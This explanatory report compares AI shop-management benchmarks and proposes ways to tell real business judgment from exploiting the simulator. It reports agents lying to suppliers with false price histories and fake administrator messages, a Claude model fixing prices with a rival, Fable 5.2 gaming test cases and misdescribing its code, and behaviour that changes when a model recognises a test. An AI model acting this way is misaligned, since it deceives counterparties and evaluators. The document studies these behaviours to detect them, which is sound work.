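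Some of the models' mistakes were basic bookkeeping errors. In one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 units of a product in its warehouse and no recent sales, yet it ordered 80 more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone to a machine that had earned only 5.14 yuan since the previous visit, although each visit costs 35 yuan. Shi and colleagues present these as examples and did not measure how much such mistakes cost overall.

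The result also depends on how good the rule is. MerchantBench's rule uses a daily market report to replace products that have stopped selling or have supplier problems. Ten of the 16 combinations of model and software beat this rule, which is much easier to beat than AutoVend's.

### A supermarket manager with hidden information

In RetailBench, the best model, GPT-5.5, finished with 24,351, while a fixed policy that uses hidden information finished with 131,510. The policy's result shows what the supermarket could earn with better information, not what an agent should have achieved.

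Before rent, GPT-5.5 made about 102,000 from trading over the 180-day test, and the policy made about 210,000, roughly twice as much. After the fixed rent of 108,000, the policy still had a large profit, while GPT-5.5 ended with less than the 30,000 it started with.

Almost all of the difference between GPT-5.5 and the policy comes from sales volume. GPT-5.5 sold 136,405 units and made about 0.75 on each before rent, while the policy sold 267,998 and made about 0.78 on each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sold more than GPT-5.5, at 164,417, but made only about 0.54 on each and finished with 10,121.

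The other five models did not last 180 days. Grok-4.3 ran out of money after 58 days, only about a week later than a store that did nothing. Zhang and colleagues selected each model's best run, so typical results were probably worse. They also tested GPT-5.5 with only one kind of agent software but most of the other models with several, which gave those models more chances at a good result.

### Why the top earner had the worst pricing score

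In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most but also had the largest pricing regret, at 30.18 yuan per machine per day, compared with 4.32 for the rule and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Over 20 machines and 180 days, GPT-6.1 Sol's regret totals about 109,000 yuan.

Shi and colleagues calculate this regret by keeping each machine's location, products and stock fixed and searching for more profitable prices. The regret is the expected gain in gross profit from switching to those prices. An empty machine has no pricing regret because it has nothing to sell. Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were empty on a quarter of machine-days and about a third full on average, while GPT-6.1 Sol kept its machines 89 percent full.

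Better stock also makes higher prices more profitable in this simulator. Suppose a machine can have at most 20 purchases a day, every product costs 6.50 yuan, and the agent charges the reference price of 10 yuan. With an elasticity of 3, AutoVend's equations give:

| Shelf | Daily profit at 10 yuan | Best price | Daily profit at that price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical real shelf | 48 yuan | About 15 yuan | 66 yuan | 18 yuan |
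| Shelf full of the most attractive products | 68 yuan | 20 yuan, the highest allowed | 218 yuan | 150 yuan |

Both agents charge the same prices, but the one with the better shelf earns more and has eight times the regret. As in the earlier AutoVend example, the full shelf loses few sales when all its prices rise together, though a real vending business may lose more.

Stock may explain only part of GPT-6.1 Sol's regret. The rule chose only slightly better products by AutoVend's measure, but its pricing regret was one-seventh of GPT-6.1 Sol's, probably because it kept testing prices. GPT-6.1 Sol gained more from keeping its machines full than it lost through weak pricing.

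Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and made the most gross profit per yuan of inventory, but its final balance was the second lowest. An agent that buys only a few safe products can score well on both measures while missing most of the sales its machines could make.

### Growth, caution and the average score

GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in E-Commerce Bench by trading on a much larger scale, even though other models bargained better and almost all of them avoided fraud better. Its spending on fraudulent suppliers and their share of its budget imply total purchases of about ¥3.7 million a year, compared with about ¥1.4 million for Claude Fable 5. It made roughly ¥0.36 of profit per yuan spent on stock, while Claude Fable 5 made ¥0.49.

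Claude Fable 5 also made more profit per tool call than GPT-5.6 Sol, at ¥479 compared with ¥363. GPT-5.6 Sol still made more total profit because it used two and a half times as many calls. A company that paid heavily for each call might prefer Claude Fable 5, but the benchmark's main score does not include that cost.

To grow fast, an agent has to keep its money in inventory instead of in the bank. Fan and colleagues found that the two top earners held the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. The three models that always kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh.

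But spending too quickly can end the business. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any sales revenue became available. GPT-5.5 still came third, with an average of ¥702,000, so its three surviving runs must have averaged nearly ¥1.2 million. Scoring by average encourages such risks, because a bankrupt run costs the agent little more than its ¥100,000 stake, while a successful one can gain ten times that. An owner with only one business might reasonably choose a model that earns less but survives every time.

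Agents could have avoided some bankruptcies without growing more slowly. On 66 of the 177 days that began with an overdrawn bank account, the agent could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money from its platform wallet.

### Tracing profit to single decisions

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) links each gain or loss to the information an agent used and the action it took, because final balances cannot show which decisions made the money. The agents start with $80,000 and run a cross-border wholesale shop for 30 simulated days.

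In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose a suitable supplier for one product, calculated the full cost of delivering it to Brazil, and earned a 31.5 percent margin. It underestimated the delivery cost of another product and sold it at a margin of −37.0 percent. The run's overall result would not show this difference between the two products.

Pan and colleagues also compare how two models responded to a new tariff. Gemini 3.5 Flash checked the new rate, paused sales to the United States, and resumed them on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff. It earned $2,136 on the resulting order. MiniMax M2.5 resumed sales without checking the rate and lost $34 on its order. The orders may have differed in size, so the $2,170 gap does not measure the value of checking the tariff. To measure it, researchers would need to return to the same moment and change only that decision, which Business Arena's saved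 states allow them to do.

Fines explain much of the worst result, MiniMax M2.5's final balance of $20,856. Each sale without a required permit costs at least $500, and the minimum rises to $2,500 from the fifth violation. MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines. Without them, it would have lost about $7,000 instead of $59,000.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged $188,488 over ten runs. A fixed strategy written by experts reached $436,195 using only information the agents could see. The strategy continually updates its estimates of demand and of the profit from selling each product in each country, then uses them to set prices, advertising and orders. As in AutoVend, the experts had the advantage of designing it for this market.

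### What these economies pay for

Business Arena provides the most direct evidence of how much each skill is worth in a simulated economy. Pan and colleagues took a competent fixed policy and, for one task at a time, replaced its approach with each of two poor alternatives. The table shows how much more the original policy earned than the better of the two altered versions.

| Task | Competent approach | Better of the two poor approaches | Extra final net worth |
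|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | Use evidence of demand | Buy only cheap products | $63,600 |
| Pricing | Cover all costs and keep sales up | Charge an extreme markup | $50,300 |
| Tariffs | Include them when choosing markets | Do not choose markets actively | $25,900 |
| Market news | Check it before investing | Follow every rumour | $6,600 |
| Customer questions | Answer with relevant facts | Send generic replies | $5,600 |

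These amounts depend on how bad the alternatives are. An extreme markup is a much worse mistake than a price 10 percent too high, so the pricing figure overstates what a fairly good agent could gain from better prices. Still, choosing products well was worth 11 times as much as answering customers well. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84 percent of customer inquiries into sales, compared with 57 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini earned much more overall.

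The MerchantBench results also suggest that product choice matters, since people made less per order but found products that sold far more. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent can reinvest its profits in more stock and stores, so a model that grows quickly can do well despite mediocre bargaining. A single vending machine has much less room to grow. Once it is well stocked, lowering wholesale costs is one of the few ways left to increase profit, which may be why Andon Labs finds cheap sourcing among its top-scoring agents.

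A model that suits one of these economies may therefore do badly in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 15 models in Business Arena but 14th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench, where two of its five runs went bankrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in both and had the highest average in MerchantBench across the two kinds of software. Its consistency is better evidence of general business ability than first place in any one simulation.

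## Exploiting the simulator or judging the business

An agent can do well in a simulated business by buying, pricing and selling sensibly, or through *simulator exploitation*, which means earning money from a feature of the simulation that has no counterpart in the business it represents. An agent doesn't have to intend this. An agent that keeps raising the price of milk in EcoGym because its revenue never falls is exploiting a gap in the demand formula, even if its reasoning never mentions a simulation.

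Exploiting the simulator is different from misconduct. An agent that invents a competing quote behaves badly, but the same lie could work on a real supplier. Memorizing the names of a benchmark's fraudulent suppliers harms nobody, but it makes the agent's score useless as evidence of how well it would choose suppliers elsewhere.

### Three tests for a profitable move

The *rule-change test* checks whether a move would still benefit the agent if the designers changed an arbitrary rule. A rule is arbitrary if a different one would represent the business equally well. The random seed and the choice of language model that plays a supplier are arbitrary, but customers' tendency to buy less when prices rise is not.

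The *owner test* is whether a competent owner who believed the setting was real would make the same move. The *evidence test* is whether the agent relies on evidence it gathered while running the business or on knowledge of the test.

A move can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| Move | Does it still pay after a rule change? | Would a competent owner do it? | What does the agent rely on? |
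|---|---|---|---|
| Win a discount by promising regular orders | Usually | Yes | The supplier's replies |
| Win a discount with a fake message from the system's administrator | Only if the new supplier model is equally gullible | No | Knowledge of language models |
| Stop offering discounts after they reduce sales | Not if an ordinary demand curve replaces the odd one | Yes | Sales records |
| Charge $200 for milk | Not if customers can shop elsewhere | No | Sales records |
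| Avoid suppliers that cheated in earlier runs | Not if the designers create new suppliers | An owner would have no earlier runs | Knowledge of the test |
| Stock up for a shopping festival it remembers | Yes, if the simulator follows the real calendar | Yes | General knowledge |

### Good methods with artificial rewards

In the first two rows, the agent persuades a supplier played by a model to lower its price. If the supplier's prompt sets a floor of $1.00 a can and the agent pays 60 cents, an agent buying ten cans a day saves $1,460 a year compared with paying the floor price. Sending a fake message from an administrator is clearly exploitation. Promising regular orders is ordinary bargaining, but a real wholesaler would still refuse to go below its floor, so the last 40 cents of the discount are artificial even when the agent's argument is sound.

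Discounts in E-Commerce Bench raise a similar problem. In 16 of its 60 product categories, sales peak at the reference price and fall when the agent charges less. An agent might try a 30 percent discount, see sales drop by a third and go back to the reference price. A good shopkeeper would do the same with those figures. The conclusion that discounts reduce sales would be wrong in most real shops, but the habit of testing prices would still be useful there.

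For this reason, a researcher should apply the rule-change test to the agent's method as well as the particular price. If the designers replaced the odd curve with a straight line, an agent that learns from sales would run the same trial and keep the discount. An agent that, from its first day, avoided discounts in exactly those 16 categories and offered them everywhere else must have learned the curves from another source, such as the public code.

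The milk example shows that an agent can rely on evidence and still exploit the simulator. With a constant elasticity of one, an agent that raised the price step by step would see profit rise each time. An owner would follow the same evidence for a while, but would expect customers to leave long before the price reached $200.

A price cap is only a partial remedy. If an item with this elasticity costs the agent $1 and sells ten units a day at $2, doubling the price to $4 raises the daily profit from $10 to $15. That is half of the possible gain, and a limit of twice the reference price, like the one in AutoVend, would still allow it. To remove it, the designer has to change the demand curve, for instance by giving customers another shop.

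An observant agent can also find an artificial clue. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, honest suppliers have lower identification numbers. An owner who noticed this after a few bad orders would certainly use it, and might reasonably guess that the higher numbers belonged to newer accounts. The clue passes the owner test and the evidence test but fails the rule-change test, because the designers could have numbered the suppliers in any order. The designers are at fault here, and the agent deserves some credit for noticing the pattern.

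### What an agent may remember

A model carries no memory between runs, but its developer could train it on many runs of the same simulation, or its training data could include published code and logs. E-Commerce Bench uses the same random numbers in every run, so such training could reveal the best-selling products and the dates of heatwaves before the simulated year begins.

It could also know all 152 fraudulent suppliers by name. By the earlier rough estimate for short deliveries, this knowledge would have saved GPT-5.6 Sol about ¥241,000, or 17 percent of its final assets. Designers still have a good reason to keep the world fixed, since all models then face the same conditions and fewer runs are needed to compare them. The drawback of a fixed world grows as more information about it becomes public.

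MerchantBench has a subtler version of the problem because it replays real orders from June 2025 to May 2026. A model trained on later text may have read which toys or gadgets became popular in those months. A shop owner in June 2025 could not have known this, so using that knowledge fails the owner test, even if the agent knows nothing about the benchmark.

An agent that remembers a real shopping festival such as 11.11 and orders extra stock is showing business knowledge, not exploiting the simulator. An owner in China who forgot the date would be incompetent. E-Commerce Bench uses fictional festival names, which makes it a better test of learning but a worse test of everything a useful shop manager knows.

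Running the same agent once with real names and once with fictional ones would show how much its memory helps it. The designers would also have to move the dates, since a model may recognise a large sale on 11 November even under a fictional name.

### Claude Fable 5.2 recognises the test

The clearest case of an agent knowing it was in a test came in November 2026, when Andon Labs ran Claude Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元, Andon Labs posted that the model knew it was being tested and had read the benchmark's paper. Fable 5.2 wrote that it remembered from the paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales.

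It then took a supplier's closure for a set-up, treated customer complaints as test questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake. These suspicions were partly correct, because Andon Labs openly lists supplier closures, cheating and refund demands among the test's features.

The instructions make the test easy to recognise, even for a model that wasn't trained on the paper, because a real manager would rarely receive a job description like this one. They name the agent Charles Paxton, give it a job at a company called Vendings and Stuff, and tell it that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance after a year.

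Fable 5.2 finished 12th with $9,628, while the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had $16,484. The rank makes the result look worse than it was. The same balance would have placed sixth in late September, before at least six better results joined the leaderboard. It was also 78 percent higher than the $5,422 average that Andon Labs had reported for the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1.

Still, 12th place is surprising for a model this capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

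### Why knowing the test need not raise the score

The details Fable 5.2 remembered were of little use. The paper names the three figures used to calculate each product's demand, but to set a price the agent needs their values for that product, which a language model generated separately for each item. The paper describes the original test, and Andon Labs has since changed the suppliers, customers and scoring.

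Even the exact values would have added little profit. For the can in the earlier examples, an agent that knew the straight-line formula would earn only about $76 a year more than one that charged the reference price. Fable 5.2 lost much more by paying 40 percent more for the same goods. If the can cost $1.40 instead of $1.00, the highest possible daily profit would fall to $7.01, a loss of about $1,170 a year.

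The best response to most staged problems is the same as the best response to real ones, so doubting whether a supplier is real does not help the agent. If a supplier of cans closes, the agent needs another one, whether the closure was scripted or the owner retired.

Suspicion can do harm by making the agent too cautious, which may be one reason Fable 5.2 placed small orders. But Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its poor result, and 新智元 also mentions weak bargaining and poor memory. A model could have all three weaknesses without suspecting anything.

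In principle, an agent that knows no real money is at stake could just as easily take larger risks. An earlier Claude model also indicated it knew its vending business was simulated, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The model beat its rivals, fixed the price of bottled water with one of them, and raised its Kit Kat prices by 75 percent when a competitor ran out.

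The effect may depend on what a model infers about the test's purpose. It has a reason to be careful if it infers that researchers will grade its conduct, but a reason to try anything that makes money if it infers that only the balance matters.

### How often models notice a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to recognise when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) contrasts it with *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not the system believes it is in a test. A model can be both aware and invariant. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude encourages this combination by allowing the model to point out a suspected test but advising it to act as if the consequences may be real.

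Anthropic measured awareness of being tested in automated audits of its models' behavior. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from one to ten. A score of six or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The table compares the share of transcripts scoring six or more with the models' vending results. The audits covered the Mythos versions and Andon Labs tested the Fable versions, but Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

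| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness affected a choice | Average Vending-Bench 2 balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | $11,182 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 35% | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | $9,235 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 / Fable 5.2 | 43% | $9,628 |

There is no clear pattern, though four models are too few to reveal a weak one. The audits used other situations, so a model may recognise a vending test more or less often than it recognised those. cheema also objects that Anthropic's wording leaves the true share unclear and that the company doesn't report the direction or size of the effect on behavior.

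In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured that effect in one environment built to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

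However, Fable 5.2 still exploited flawed scoring on an ordinary programming task. It did extra work outside the part that the test measured and tailored its solution to the test cases. The model seems to avoid shortcuts that look like bait but still take less obvious ones. In a vending test, a fake administrator's message might look like bait, but an oddly generous demand curve probably would not.

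### How far the leaders are from a good strategy

Andon Labs estimates that in a good year the business would make $206 a day for 302 days, leaving 63 days for finding suppliers and building up stock. The best model so far, Gemini 4 Carbon, made about $44 a day over the whole year. Its final balance is 26 percent of the $63,000 estimate.

To reach the daily figure at the $1.05 margin on a can of Red Bull in the first section, the agent would have to sell nearly 200 items a day. The instructions for Anthropic's real office shop allow about ten items per slot. If the simulated machine has the same capacity per slot and the original twelve slots, it holds about 120 items, and an agent that sold all of them every day would still need to earn $1.72 on each. The agent therefore has to find products with high margins, buy them cheaply and keep the machine full, because small improvements in price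 would not be enough.

The gap shows that the test can still separate better models from worse ones. It is also some evidence against large-scale exploitation, because if the leading agents could reliably talk suppliers into almost any price, they should be much closer to $63,000. A smaller part of their profit could still be artificial. If $3,000 of Gemini 4 Carbon's balance came from discounts that no real wholesaler would give, nobody could tell from the balance, but without that money it would have come third in September's ranking instead of first.

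Some of the gap reflects unequal information rather than missing business judgment. Andon Labs built the simulator and made its estimate knowing how customers and suppliers work, while an agent has to spend time and money finding out. A fixed strategy that uses only the information available to the agent, such as those in AutoVend and Business Arena, is a fairer target.

If the best score keeps rising by $822 a month, the rate Andon Labs measured, it will reach the estimate in nearly five years, though progress may not stay that steady. If a score suddenly jumped to $60,000, evaluators should read the agent's emails closely before crediting it with better judgment.

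### From the simulation to real customers

The most direct way to test whether a score reflects business ability is to give the same model a real business. Project Vend was an early attempt at this, meant to show how the simulated research carried over to a physical shop. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent could go bankrupt, as in the simulation, but it had to persuade real people to pay.

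A formula that turns prices into sales cannot show how readily the agent gives away discounts and goods, because its customers never ask for them. But the trial was not a clean test of whether simulated results transfer to a real shop. It involved one model and one shop for about a month. The customers worked for an AI company and could message the shopkeeper whenever they liked. People from Andon Labs answered the agent's questions for free and did the physical work, for which the instructions set an hourly fee.

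Andon Labs later put agents in charge of more real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of them had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. Because of this help, the record overstates how well the agents performed. However, the models are more than a year old, and newer ones earn far more in the simulation.

In one of the report's examples, a customer found nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for a later purchase. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, sold him credit at its Happy Hour price. At a 20 percent discount, for example, the agent would receive $8 now and owe $10 worth of goods later, which amounts to borrowing at 25 percent interest over however long the customer chose to wait. A customer had also asked the agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and Andon Labs thinks the agent prioritized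 those scores over profit.

A customer simulated by a demand formula could not have caused this mistake, because a person had to invent a rival goal and talk the agent into it. Even if the agent never exploited the simulator, its simulated score could still fail to predict such behavior.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models come up with their own businesses and run them for real money. On 5 December 2026, it listed 15 online businesses, including Tacky & Bright and Same Day Funeral Programs. They had made 12 sales between them, and ten had sold nothing. All 15 had lost money, from $18 to $503 each and about $2,740 in total.

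The profit ranking so far favors businesses that do little. Exhibit Volume, run by an OpenAI model, had the smallest loss and no sales. Santa Picked Up, run by an Anthropic model, had made four sales but lost $177. New businesses usually spend money before they earn any, so these early losses are weak evidence of how the businesses will do in the long run.

The task is also harder in ways that have little to do with running a shop. A vending agent starts with a machine where people already buy snacks, while an agent with a new website has to choose something people want and get strangers to notice it. A model that buys stock well and keeps a vending machine full could fail at both. The losses therefore don't show that high vending scores come from exploiting the simulator, but they are a good reason not to treat those scores as a forecast of real profits.

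A closer comparison would put several models in charge of similar real machines, with the same starting money and products, and have staff do only what the agents instruct. The amounts earned would differ from those in the simulation, but the models might still rank in the same order. If five models did so, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because two random rankings of five match only 1 time in 120.

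### Changing the hidden figures

Designers can look for exploitation at lower cost by altering the simulation, for example by giving the products new hidden values while leaving the instructions unchanged. The change has to be large enough to affect profit. Replacing a straight-line demand curve with a constant-elasticity one would have little effect, since an agent that kept charging $2.17 for the example can would lose only 5 percent of the available profit.

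A better test is to double the reference price to $4, as if the machine stood in an airport. The best price on the straight line then rises to $3.83 and earns $30.10 a day. An agent that stayed at $2.17 because it remembered typical vending prices would earn $19.69 a day, about 35 percent less. Designers could also make the change halfway through the year and count how many days the agent takes to respond.

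A lower balance after such a change would not by itself prove exploitation, because the new business might be harder. The designers should compare each agent's profit with what a sensible fixed strategy earns in the same version, to see whether the agent's share of the attainable profit has fallen.

Luck makes small effects expensive to detect. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 around GPT-6 Astra's average balance over five runs. If that is a standard error, two versions would have to differ by about $3,000, a fifth of the balance, for the difference to equal two standard errors. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 20 runs of each version. At $810 a run, those 40 runs would cost $32,400.

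### New suppliers and unseen worlds

Designers could test for arguments that work only on a particular language model by having a different model play the suppliers. If an agent's profit then drops sharply, its discounts may have depended on the old model's weaknesses. But the new model may also just bargain harder, since models from different companies differ in how hard they bargain.

Replaying the agent's emails would separate these explanations and cost less than running a simulated year. Researchers could send each of the messages that won the largest discounts to several models and a few people who work in wholesale. A promise of regular orders should have some effect on all of them. If an argument persuades only one model and none of the people, the agent is exploiting that model.

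Designers can detect memorized details by publishing one version of the world for practice and scoring agents on secret versions with new supplier names, demand figures and random numbers. A large gap between an agent's public and secret scores would suggest that it knew the public version. Otherwise the gap should be small, since new random numbers changed the result of the fixed program in AutoVend by only about 1 percent.

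When an agent runs in a secret world through a company's online service, that company's computers receive the emails and sales reports, so the world does not stay secret forever. A designer worried about later training on those records should use each world for a limited time and then replace it.

Someone other than the designer should also run some of these tests. Epoch AI only republishes Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 results, so its page is not an independent check.

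### Reading what the agent wrote

Transcripts can show why an agent made a profitable move. Reviewers could apply a rule as strict as the one Andon Labs uses for lies. They could count a move as exploitation if the agent justifies it by how the simulator works, or if the agent could not have learned from its history that the move would be profitable.

Some cases would remain hard to judge. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 assumed that the prices it had agreed with the wholesaler Eby-Brown were about 1.2 times a "benchmark" for each product. It then set its counter-offers at about 0.95 times that benchmark, or about 0.79 times the agreed prices. Andon Labs caught it sending a new supplier a false price history based on the same 0.79 factor.

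Opus 5.5 may have used "benchmark" to mean an ordinary market price, which experienced buyers try to estimate from past deals, or it may have been trying to reconstruct a hidden number in the simulator. The email was a lie in either case, but only the second reading suggests that the model was exploiting the simulator. Researchers could check whether it mentioned the simulation elsewhere in the run, and whether it kept using the same multiples after other suppliers' prices stopped fitting them.

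A model's own explanation is not enough to establish why it made a choice. Its awareness of a test can affect the choice without appearing in the text, which is why Anthropic's auditors also examined internal states. The explanation can also be false. When a grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's account of its work was so convincing, but then found that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. Reviewers of a simulated shop should therefore compare an agent's stated reasons with its orders, its prices and the evidence it looked up before each decision.
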